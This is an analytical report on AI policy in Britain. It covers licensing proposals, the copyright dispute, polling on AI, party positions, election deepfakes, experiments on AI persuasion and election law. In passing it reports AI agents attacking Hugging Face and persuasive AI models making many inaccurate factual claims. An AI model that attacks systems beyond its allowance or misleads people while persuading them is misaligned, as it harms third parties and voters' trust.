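Whether licensing would burden small companies depends on how the rules are drafted. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 calculations, a scale that only well-funded companies reach. Large data centres would need another, and anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third. Approval for the third would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable. The critics have a point about this licence, because a small company would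 still have to apply and might have to argue about what "significantly" means.

Other parts of the plan would badly hurt the large companies. The plan would ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which frontier companies already rely on them to do. It is hard to see why a company would secretly want that rule.

Some politicians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists give the same warning, that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees gave up valuable shares for the same reason. This is a good answer about motives, though sincere people can be mistaken. Tallinn, who backs ControlAI, was an early investor in Anthropic. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of such an investment, so his support is poor evidence of a scheme to enrich the company.

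Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Breese describes legislators as caught between the two concerns, and mentions effects on mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. The objection was a fair criticism of the Bletchley summit, which concentrated on extreme risks, but it does not fit what Parliament has done since. MPs and peers have legislated on sexual deepfakes and chatbots, while frontier developers still have no general safety duties.

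### What the creative industries won

The companies have not always got their way, even with so much access. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner had opted out. The idea already had opponents in Parliament, where the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had told the government earlier that year that it "cannot sit on its hands" while developers exploited other people's work, according to SCL.

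The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through the Lords at the time. It mostly concerned data sharing and digital identity, but Kidron used it to propose that AI companies disclose which works they had trained on. Peers voted for her amendments in January 2025, and the government's majority in the Commons removed them. Between 12 May and 4 June peers sent the bill back four more times with some version of the demand, first by 272 votes to 125 and finally by 221 to 116. They gave way a week later, and the bill became law on 19 June.

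The creative industries did not win the duty to disclose, but they did get a legal requirement for the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Ministers later dropped the opt-out scheme as their preferred policy. In autumn 2026 Narayan cited copyright law, which his government had hoped to relax, as a reason why Britain did not need a bill on superintelligence.

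People who worry about future AI disasters would find this campaign hard to copy. Musicians and authors could say exactly what they would lose, because they already owned it. They had unions, trade associations and publishers to organise them, and lawyers who could sue. Over 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and more than 400 artists and executives, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter to the Prime Minister. Newspapers put the campaign on their front pages, partly because they feared losing money themselves.

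The demand was also simple, because a peer could believe that a company should say whose books it had copied without predicting what AI would do in 2030. ControlAI's supporters, by contrast, have to persuade colleagues that a system nobody has built would be dangerous, that a law could identify it in advance, and that foreign companies would obey. The whole population would benefit, so no trade association represents the beneficiaries and few of them will write to an MP about it.

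After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, AI risk had identifiable British victims. But the benefit claimants who lost access to their accounts mainly need the department to protect its computers, and ministers can meet that demand by paying for better defences, without regulating AI developers.

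## What voters think about AI and where the parties stand

Most British adults want more regulation of AI, but hardly any mention AI when a pollster asks what matters most to the country. AI therefore has low salience, meaning that people give it little weight unless somebody raises it. A position usually wins a party votes only if it is popular and the issue is salient, because people choose between parties on the few issues they care about most.

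### What people answer when asked about AI

One of the more reliable surveys comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, paid for it. The research organisation NatCen carried it out in November 2024 on a panel recruited by random sampling, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. Of 3,513 people, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

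The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* gives the wording behind the earlier 72% figure. The survey asked people what might make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose an option on laws that covered both banning some uses of AI and guiding all the others. This does not quite show that 72% want a new law. In the same survey, 59% chose a clear way to appeal to a human against an AI's decision.

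Large majorities also favour regulation when asked more directly. In spring 2024 academics asked people in 11 countries whether an independent authority should monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. More than four in five people in the United Kingdom were in favour, the highest share in the study, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). In September 2026 the polling company Opinium found that 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, which reported the poll exclusively, does not give the sample size or identify who paid for the poll.

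In December 2025 YouGov polled 1,287 adults online, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Of all respondents, 29% were very concerned and 45% were somewhat concerned (the shares don't add up to 75% because of rounding). The 29% is the better measure of strong feeling, since it is easy to answer "somewhat concerned", and people who do may stop worrying as soon as the survey ends.

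When asked about their own lives, people name more ordinary dangers. A publicly funded survey of 3,510 adults by the Office for National Statistics, or ONS (2026), in June 2026 found that 81% thought AI could make it hard for them to tell whether news or information is fake, 77% thought it could use their personal data without consent, and 63% thought it could expose them to more cybercrime. In DSIT's *Public Engagement Survey*, which the government ran the previous winter, 74% worried that information from AI might be wrong.

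*Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports that seven in ten people worry about AI's economic effects, six in ten think it will destroy more jobs than it creates, and one in five expect civil unrest. The university's own institutes conducted the research, and Opinium did the fieldwork in April, with a public sample of 2,000 people aged 16 and over. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports that the study also found strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining.

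People are less worried about their current job. YouGov compared several Western countries and found that 67% to 80% of workers in each were not worried about AI's effect on that job. About a third of Britons were worried about their future careers. Nearly half of adults under 50 told the ONS that AI could put people's jobs at risk, though thinking so doesn't mean they were worried.

AI companies are unpopular in Britain. In autumn 2026 YouGov found that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of them, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. People who used AI every day were the only group with more favourable than unfavourable views. Trust in government is also limited. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* (2026) reports an EY survey in which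 43% trusted companies that use AI and 41% trusted government agencies to manage AI-related data well. EY sells advice on AI, so it benefits if businesses think they must solve a trust problem, but its results are consistent with YouGov's.

A politician who proposes to regulate AI companies would therefore be challenging an unpopular industry, but the public may doubt that the state can regulate it.

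### How wording moves the answers

In January 2025 ControlAI paid YouGov to ask 2,344 British adults about outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 60% were in favour. Twenty months later only 18% told Opinium that development of the most powerful systems should stop altogether, although warnings about AI had become far more common by then. The difference in the answers offered probably explains much of the gap. Opinium also offered a pause until stronger safeguards were in place, and 37% chose it. Some of those people might well have supported a ban if the only choices had been yes and no.

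The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, paid Freshwater Strategy to survey British voters. A majority said it would be concerning if Britain regulated AI more than other countries do, according to Advanced Television's *Research: British voters back AI-friendly copyright reform* (2026). The association's summary links that concern to slower innovation and companies moving abroad. If the survey question also mentioned those consequences, it encouraged respondents to say they were concerned.

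The industry's result is compatible with Opinium's, because someone can want more regulation than Britain has now without wanting more than France has. But a minister could quote either poll to support a decision already taken, and neither measures support for a real bill with its costs stated.

Offering a middle option also affects poll results. The ONS let people answer that AI's risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did. Only 38% thought the risks were greater, about half the share who told YouGov they were concerned about a threat to humanity. The two questions measure different things, but a headline writer could describe either result as "public fear of AI".

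The Tony Blair Institute, which favours faster AI adoption, published a poll in which 38% of more than 3,700 adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). The result is more believable because it goes against the institute's own position. The institute also found that people with good personal experiences of AI still worried about its effect on society, so getting more people to use it may not be enough to win them over.

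### How few people bring it up

The Ipsos Issues Index is the standard British measure of which issues the public considers important. Interviewers ask people to name the most important issue facing Britain and then any other important issues, without reading out a list. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% of 1,004 adults interviewed by telephone mentioned AI or technology at all, and fewer than 0.5% named it as the most important issue. Immigration came first with 41%, followed by the economy with 34%.

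Surveys that show people a list produce much larger numbers for almost everything. The ONS does this, and its results from October 2026 look very different from those in Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), published the same day:

| Issue | Named without a list (Ipsos, November 2026) | Chosen from a list (ONS, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
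| Prices or cost of living | 37% | 90% |
| Immigration | 37% | 59% |
| Economy | 31% | 71% |
| NHS | 17% | 79% |

Ticking the NHS takes no effort, and most people do think it is important. The 17% are those who had it in mind already.

This is why AI can be a leading worry in one poll and barely register in Ipsos's. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United Kingdom, about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third ranked AI development among them, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Those respondents were ranking concerns for the years ahead, whereas Ipsos asks about Britain today.

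The Ipsos figure may understate the political weight of AI, because Ipsos would count some AI-related worries under other issues. A worker who fears that software will replace her might answer "unemployment", which 8% mentioned in January, and somebody worried about hackers might answer "defence" or "crime". But to win these people over by talking about frontier models, a party would first have to persuade them that AI was the cause of their problem.

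### What the incidents changed

The share of adults who told the ONS that AI brings more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. The fieldwork ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so that summer's incidents cannot have caused the rise. Worries about jobs and fake images, and everyday experience of chatbots, are more likely causes.

Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (11 September 2026) found that 62% of British adults feared technological progress was "destroying our lives", the highest share since Ipsos first asked in 1997. Only 35% thought AI was having a positive effect on the world, down seven points in a year.

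The warnings from inside the AI industry that September seem to have reached people. In Opinium's poll, almost one in four said the warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. Most of these had only cut back. People often misreport their own habits, so company data on usage would be better evidence of a drop in use.

There is no sign of a similar jump in salience. In September, Ipsos' *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) reported that immigration was still first, with 44%, and that concern about inflation and defence was rising. AI was not among the top five in November either, so at most 17% mentioned it. It could have risen from January's 2%, perhaps by a lot, but it had not become one of the country's main political subjects. The ONS did not report AI among the leading issues in October.

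Ipsos published its November index a week before the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, so the index does not measure the attack's effect on public opinion. The importance people give an issue can change quickly when it affects them directly. Mentions of inflation rose seven points between October and November 2026. The share of people naming immigration as an important issue fell from 50% in November 2025 (Ipsos, *Half see immigration as an important issue facing Britain*, 2025) to 37% a year later.

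### What a party would gain in votes

Opinium found that 69% favour more AI regulation and 6% favour less. These figures look encouraging for a party that might make stricter AI regulation the centre of its next election campaign.

About 28.8 million people voted in 2024. If fewer than 0.5% of them think AI is the most important issue, as Ipsos found in January, that is fewer than 144,000 people. If they are as likely as everyone else to want more regulation, about 99,000 of them would like the party's policy, or roughly 150 in an average constituency. Some already vote for the party and others never would, but if a quarter of them switched, the party would gain about 38 votes per seat. In 2024, only three of the 650 seats had a majority smaller than that.

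Counting everyone who mentioned AI at all would raise the gain to about 150 votes per seat, still less than the majority in nearly every constituency. The quarter is a guess, and the 2% comes from only about 20 people in Ipsos' sample, so the true figure could easily have been 1% or 3%. These uncertainties are too small to make the campaign worthwhile, though a threefold or fourfold rise in salience since January would start to do so in the closest seats.

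The popularity of regulation also makes it harder for a party to gain an advantage by promising it. A party gains most from an issue when its opponents are stuck with the unpopular side, but so few voters oppose regulation that a rival could make the same promise and lose hardly any votes.

Ministers also have reason to act because voters may blame them if something goes wrong. Even a voter who has never thought about AI policy may turn against a government that cannot pay benefits on time. The Week quoted Andrew McDonald of Politico, who wrote after Burnham's November warning that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue".

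### Where the parties stand

In the table, "none found" means that there was no published position to report. It does not prove that the party has no view.

| Party | 2024 manifesto on AI | Response to Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Binding rules for the most powerful models, fewer planning obstacles for data centres, a National Data Library | Its leader gave the warning |
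| Conservative | Over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, partly for research into safe use | None found |
| Liberal Democrat | A regulatory framework for AI in every sector, and common global standards for testing and auditing it | A senior peer said the guardrails needed much more work |
| Reform UK | None found | None found |
| Green | Precautionary regulation in line with Europe, with protection for workers and artists | None found |
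| SNP | None found | None found |
| Plaid Cymru | None found | None found |

Press coverage partly explains the lack of responses. The Week collected comment on the warning from several newspapers and magazines, and ITPro asked a technology executive for his view in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Neither quoted an opposition politician. Journalists would probably have sought opposition comment if they had expected the parties to disagree.

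**Labour** has the most detailed position and is the most divided. Burnham wants international principles before a British bill, and told MPs that AI "can be a major force for good", LBC reported. Some in his party want to go much further. The LabourList article that quoted the manifesto back at ministers also proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. Others are more concerned about work. When Starmer launched his AI plan in January 2025, two of Labour's big union donors, Unite and UNISON, warned about surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. Starmer had said the question was not "the loss of jobs" but "the change in jobs", according to LabourList's *AI* (2025).

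**The Conservatives** can claim credit for the Bletchley summit and AISI, which both date from Sunak's government. In opposition they have pursued specific measures, such as Ben Spencer's amendment on AI incidents. Lord Holmes' AI bill was his own, not party policy. It is unclear whether a Conservative government would give anyone the power to stop an unsafe model.

**The Liberal Democrats** have done the most of any opposition party to raise AI risk in Parliament, mainly through Ed Davey and Lord Clement-Jones. In their manifesto, they had already called for common international standards on testing. Yet hardly any of their MPs appear on ControlAI's list of supporters, so the list is a poor guide to a party's views.

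**Reform UK**'s position is the hardest to determine because it appears to have published no policy on frontier AI developers. The party led national opinion polls for much of 2025, so it could plausibly form or join a government. Its clearest commitment in this area, made in July 2025 on free speech grounds, is to repeal the Online Safety Act, which ministers plan to use against illegal content from chatbots.

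**The Greens'** manifesto came closest to the precautionary view that developers should first show that a system is safe. All four Green MPs elected in 2024 have signed ControlAI's statement.

**The SNP and Plaid Cymru** have shown interest mainly through individual MPs, most of whom have also signed that statement. The Scottish Government, which the SNP has led since 2007, published a strategy in 2021 for using AI in a trustworthy and inclusive way.

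### Which AI issues have reached elections

Children's online safety has gone furthest as an election issue, because the parties disagree about it and parents can picture the harm. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in January 2026 to ban under-16s from social media. After Reform promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, Labour accused Reform of leaving children unprotected. Most of this argument is about social media, but it now also covers chatbots, and parties can campaign on protecting children from them without having to explain frontier models.

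The share of adults who chose employment as an important issue in the ONS survey rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and was 51% in October. AI is only part of the reason. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* also points to redundancies, a slowing labour market and stagnating wages, and suggests that AI is making those fears worse. Politicians have little agreement on AI's economic effects to guide them, since scenarios from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, range from eight million lost jobs and no economic gain to no lost jobs and £306 billion a year in extra output.

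In the 11-country study, people across the political spectrum most wanted strict rules for AI at work when it cut jobs without increasing the firm's profits. Support for strict rules was much weaker when AI also created new jobs. Radical-right voters responded to these effects on jobs as strongly as anyone. Reform could therefore find an audience for a campaign against AI job losses, whatever it thinks about regulation in general.

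Data centres matter mostly to the people who live near them. Labour promised in its manifesto to make them easier to build, and in May 2025 Angela Rayner, then the housing secretary, approved one near Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire that the local council had refused. Opposition to a particular site, and to the minister who approved it, can decide a council seat, but data centres are not yet a divisive issue in national politics.

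Loss of control has none of these advantages as an election issue. Nobody in Britain can yet point to a person it has harmed, the remedy is technical, and no large party has taken the opposite side. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions may give AI-assisted hacking a better chance of becoming an election issue.

### Do views on extreme risk follow party lines?

The available evidence suggests that supporters of different parties don't differ much in their views on AI. If 75% of people are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, the concern must extend well beyond the supporters of one or two parties. NatCen found that people across the political spectrum would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it. YouGov found that dislike of AI companies varied little between parties' supporters, and far more between people who use AI and people who don't.

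Voters of different parties agree less when a question involves money. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 47% supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024. Conservative voters supported the tax by 38% to 27%, and Reform voters by 34% to 31%. The 11-country study also found that people on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right.

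The parties differ more on AI risk in Parliament than their voters do, since the MPs who support ControlAI's campaign come mostly from Labour and the smaller parties. But Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers have been among the most active members of either House on AI, so there is little sign yet that any party has decided on principle that the danger isn't real.

That could change once a bill exists. Voters who want AI regulated do not now have to say who should pay for it, and opposition parties can support safety without voting for a particular regulator. If a bill raised costs for British firms, or Donald Trump denounced it as an attack on American companies, parties on the right would have a reason to oppose it even if they believed the scientists.

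## How AI is used in British elections and what the law says

AI can influence an election even if hardly any voters name it as an issue. People can fake recordings of candidates, campaigns can use chatbots to persuade voters, and voters can ask chatbots how the parties differ. Campaigners also use AI for routine tasks such as editing photographs. British politicians talk mostly about fakes, although the best experimental evidence is about persuasion.

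### Fakes in 2024 and 2026

A deepfake is a realistic but false video, audio recording or image made with AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the general election of July 2024. They found 11 in that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections*.

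The Alan Turing Institute told Parliament in written evidence that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Misleading AI material was scarce compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with them. These findings are good evidence that AI fakes did not decide who governed Britain, but they don't rule out a small effect in a single close seat such as Hendon, which Labour won that year by 15 votes.

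The Electoral Commission, the independent regulator of elections and political finance, tried out a deepfake detection system for the 7 May 2026 elections in Scotland, Wales and much of England. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the software scanned about three million social media posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of those "really quite misleading" and referred them to the social media companies or the police. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the ten posts had not had "a giant effect". Staff reviewed only what the software had flagged, so nobody knows how many fakes it missed.

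A poll from the same weeks gives a very different impression. Opinium asked 2,005 adults for the think tank Demos, and 30% said they had seen a deepfake or AI-generated item about a politician or candidate in the month before the vote. Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent that 16% had seen more than five. But *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026) reports that the politician people named most often was Donald Trump, who was not standing, and that 39% were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake. The poll counted jokes and obvious fakes as well as deceptions, and relied on people recognising them. The commission looked only for material meant to mislead voters about candidates or the voting process, so both results could be roughly right.

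The documented cases from May are few and mostly minor. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a fake image of the Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin and a fake video of people in the street saying they would vote for Reform or Restore, another party. Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was about misleading bar charts on party leaflets.

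In a study funded by AISI, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster also examined 112 AI fakes, on all subjects, that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. They asked whether each fake created a false belief, whether enough people believed it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people could act on it. *What's the harm?* reports that only 46 met all three tests. More than half of the fakes with over a million views had little potential for harm. But AI content rose to 24% of Full Fact's fact checks, from 8% a year earlier.

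### What the persuasion experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers work at AISI. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points therefore means that average agreement was ten points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

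The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. Models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Giving the model the participant's views and background added less than one point, which is surprising given how much campaigners have worried about personally targeted messages. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.

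In another technique, a second model chose which of at least 12 possible replies was most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, about the same as a leading commercial model from 2024. A group with little money could copy the method, and an AI company's safeguards would not stop it.

The most persuasive combinations shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

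A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, British participants discussed ten policy proposals with either an AI or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

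| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Speed explains much of the difference. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

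In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. Typing probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they usually work face to face.

### Why a campaign would achieve less

The effects of these conversations fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last few days before a vote, when its opponents would also be holding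 theirs.

Attention is also harder to get outside a paid survey. The conversations with the expert humans and their AI rivals lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters will give a party's chatbot that long. Those who do may already support the party. (The participants in 2025 did carry on for longer than their fee required, so boredom may not be as great an obstacle as it seems.)

The experiments measured opinions about policies, not votes. The first 2025 experiment used issues with moderate public support, partly so that opinions could shift. In the 2026 study, the debaters chose proposals they expected to argue well. Many voters' loyalty to a party, or dislike of one, is probably firmer than their view of a single policy. In a real campaign, rivals and the press would also respond to the arguments.

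The number of votes a party could gain through long conversations with voters depends heavily on how many people it reaches. About 44,000 people voted in the average constituency in 2024. If a party got one in 50 of them into a conversation and one in 20 of those switched to it, it would gain about 44 votes. Both proportions are guesses, but they would have to be much higher for the party to win anything but a very close seat.

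The results could understate the influence of a chatbot that people consult every day, because the effect of one conversation fades but nobody in these studies had hundreds of conversations. A company could also influence opinion across the country by deciding which positions its chatbot will argue for, without any political party being involved.

### Chatbots as a source, and AI in the campaign office

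In the AISI study *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people. They estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters, or about a third of chatbot users, had used a chatbot to inform their choice in the week before the 2024 election.

The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, some of whom researched political issues with a chatbot while others searched the internet themselves. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. This result held across several models and prompts, but the trials covered political issues in general, so they do not establish that a chatbot will give the right details about a local candidate or polling station. More people use chatbots now, and Full Fact (2026) expects them to be a mainstream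 source of political information by the next general election.

There is much less evidence on the use of AI in routine campaign work, perhaps because parties have little reason to publicise it. In 2024 Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with an AI version of himself that answered voters' questions, and won 179 votes. In May 2026 an independent candidate in Glasgow Southside shared AI videos that appeared to show him meeting voters and speaking at rallies. He had labelled them "illustrative", and told Full Fact that the events were not real.

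The SNP accidentally caused confusion when it edited a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, to make a billboard clearer. Some people online concluded that the whole scene was fake, though the event had taken place. When fakes are common, a politician can also dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording as fake.

### A fake recording two days before polling

Suppose that on the Tuesday evening before a Thursday election, an anonymous account posts a fake audio recording of a parliamentary candidate boasting of taking bribes. No British offence specifically covers political deepfakes, but several older or broader laws might apply.

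| Law | What it covers | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the People Act 1983, section 106 | False statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, meant to affect the result | It fits, but police must find the culprit |
| The same Act's rules on undue influence | Deceiving voters about how an election is run, for example by giving a false date | The recording is not about the voting process |
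| Online Safety Act 2023, false communications | Knowing falsehoods meant to cause real psychological or physical harm | An intention to mislead voters is not enough |
| National Security Act 2023, foreign interference | Deception for a foreign power, or meant to benefit one | Investigators must show the foreign connection |
| Defamation | Damage to a person's reputation | The candidate must sue, which is slow and expensive |

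Section 106 is the best fit because it depends on whether a statement is false, not on how it was made. It also covers a knowingly false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, if made to help another candidate. But it does not cover lies about a candidate's political opinions, and people who share a fake recording reasonably believing it is genuine commit no offence.

The law is weaker between elections. In October 2025 a fake video appeared to show the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. When he reported it, the police told him it was not illegal, according to Luck's *Democracy in the age of deepfakes*. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) found no apparent prosecution for malicious communications over a political deepfake.

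In Britain, only a judge clearly has the power to order someone to stop publishing the recording before Thursday. The 1983 Act lets a court forbid a person to repeat a false statement about a candidate, and the candidate needs only enough evidence to suggest that the statement is false to get a temporary order. Lawyers can get an urgent hearing within hours. But the publisher is anonymous and may be abroad, and other accounts will have copied the recording by the time of the hearing.

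Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act by supervising the systems that platforms use, and it does not order them to take down individual posts. The Act requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it, but sets no deadline in hours. A platform would have to decide for itself whether the recording was false and broke election law. A platform that judged the recording legal could leave it up.

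The Electoral Commission can ask a platform to remove a fake but cannot force it to. In January 2026 it was seeking takedown powers that the courts could enforce, according to a Guardian report cited in Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Its enforcement work covers money and imprints, the labels that identify who is behind campaign material. The imprint rules cover paid adverts and material from parties and candidates, so they would not normally apply to an unpaid post by anyone else.

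The commission's new system aims to warn a candidate within three hours of a fake appearing, because a fake takes roughly that long to go viral. The candidate could then deny the recording by late on Tuesday night and spend Wednesday repeating the denial. Television and radio could help only until the polls opened, because broadcasting rules stop them discussing election issues while people are voting.

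Ireland's presidential election of October 2025 gives some idea of how the platforms might respond. Researchers flagged 85 items of electoral disinformation to companies that had signed up to a rapid response scheme, and the companies acted on 13. According to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026), they removed or blocked everything illegal but only half of the AI-generated items, and when they acted, they usually did so within 24 hours. A British platform that took 24 hours would remove the recording on Wednesday evening, after most of its audience had heard it.

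A quick denial can still work. Days before Catherine Connolly won the Irish vote, a deepfake news report showed her withdrawing. People soon exposed it, partly because the same account had earlier posted less convincing AI videos, according to The Journal's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn didn't act on 77% of misinformation* (2026).

The police would take weeks or months to find the culprit. The losing candidate could challenge the result in court, normally within 21 days. The court can cancel an election if the winner or their agent broke section 106. The Labour MP Phil Woolas lost his seat that way in 2010 over false statements about an opponent. If a stranger made the recording without the winner's help, the result would almost certainly stand.

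### What the Representation of the People Bill leaves out

The government has an elections bill before Parliament that could have changed these rules. It would lower the voting age to 16, tighten the law on donations, extend the imprint rules and strengthen the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers. Ministers introduced it on 12 February 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). Its last Commons stages were on 2 September (UK Parliament, *Representation of People Bill*, 2026), and peers were still debating it on 30 November.

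Full Fact's *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes* pointed out that the Representation of the People Bill did not deal with deepfakes when it was introduced. Samantha Dixon, a minister, told MPs that the Online Safety Act already required the removal of illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 7 Samantha Dixon contributions to the Representation of the People Bill*. That requirement would not have helped Freeman, because the police did not consider the video of him illegal.

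In the debate of 30 November, several peers asked for a ban on AI fakes of politicians and candidates. Mortimer reports that the government refused, arguing that there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. This is a serious objection to making platforms detect every fake automatically, since only 36 of the 112 items in Full Fact's study had a hidden watermark, which was the strongest evidence that AI had made them. But it is a weak objection to a criminal offence, because a court would have time to hear evidence and would reject a case that prosecutors could not prove. Under section 106, judges already have to decide whether a statement about a candidate is true.

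Freedom of speech is a better reason for caution. A badly drafted ban would cover satire, and a power to remove recordings within hours could suppress a genuine recording when voters most needed to hear it. Ofcom's advisers on disinformation warned that overreacting might be a greater threat than the falsehoods (Online Information Advisory Committee, 2026).

Full Fact (2026) helped MPs propose a different measure, an incident protocol modelled on Canada's. In Canada, a panel of senior officials can warn the public during a campaign of a threat to a fair election. A protocol like this would work better against the Tuesday recording than a new offence, because officials could warn voters without first finding out who made it. They would need a high threshold for issuing warnings, or parties would press them to rule on every disputed claim.

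British law does not generally require political advertising to be true, so a party's persuasive chatbot could mislead thousands of people about tax or immigration without breaking election law. A ban on deepfakes or an incident protocol would not deal with this problem.

The law also has a gap on social media algorithms. Rangarajan told a meeting in October 2026 that the commission thought it had detected "algorithmic bias", meaning that a platform had begun to promote one political viewpoint and suppress another at election time. He said British law had no way to deal with it. But he did not name the platform or describe the evidence, so outsiders cannot yet judge the claim.

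### Why politicians notice this risk

Political deepfakes have targeted politicians including Starmer, Freeman and the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, and any MP can imagine being next. The fake video of an MP defecting to Reform had far fewer views than many of the fakes in Full Fact's study, yet MPs discussed it at Prime Minister's Questions. No MP has yet had a comparable experience of an AI system escaping human control.

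Some part of Britain holds elections almost every May, and the next general election must be held by August 2029. Officials therefore know when the risk will arise, and can test a safeguard at one election and improve it before the next. They cannot plan this way for a loss of control of AI, because nobody can tell ministers when they must be ready for it.

Parliament also has people whose job already includes protecting elections. Full Fact (2026) reports that the science committee, the committee on national security strategy and a special conference on the safety of MPs and candidates have all considered false information. The Electoral Commission could start its trial without waiting for a new law. Campaigners could propose amendments to an elections bill, while those worried about losing control of AI had to fit their proposals into a bill on cyber security.

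## Why elected governments put off preparing for long-term risks

A government that spends money this year preparing for a serious danger may have nothing to show for it before voters judge its record, because most such dangers, unlike election fakes, are not tied to a known date. Political scientists explain in several ways why governments in this position prefer quick results to larger benefits later.

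### Reasons to wait

Suppose ministers are deciding whether to build a barrier for a town that floods badly about once in 30 years. The chance of a bad flood during a five-year Parliament is only about 16%, so a later government will probably be in office when the barrier is needed.

Even if the flood comes early and the barrier holds, voters won't see the damage it prevented, so they may think the barrier was a waste of money.

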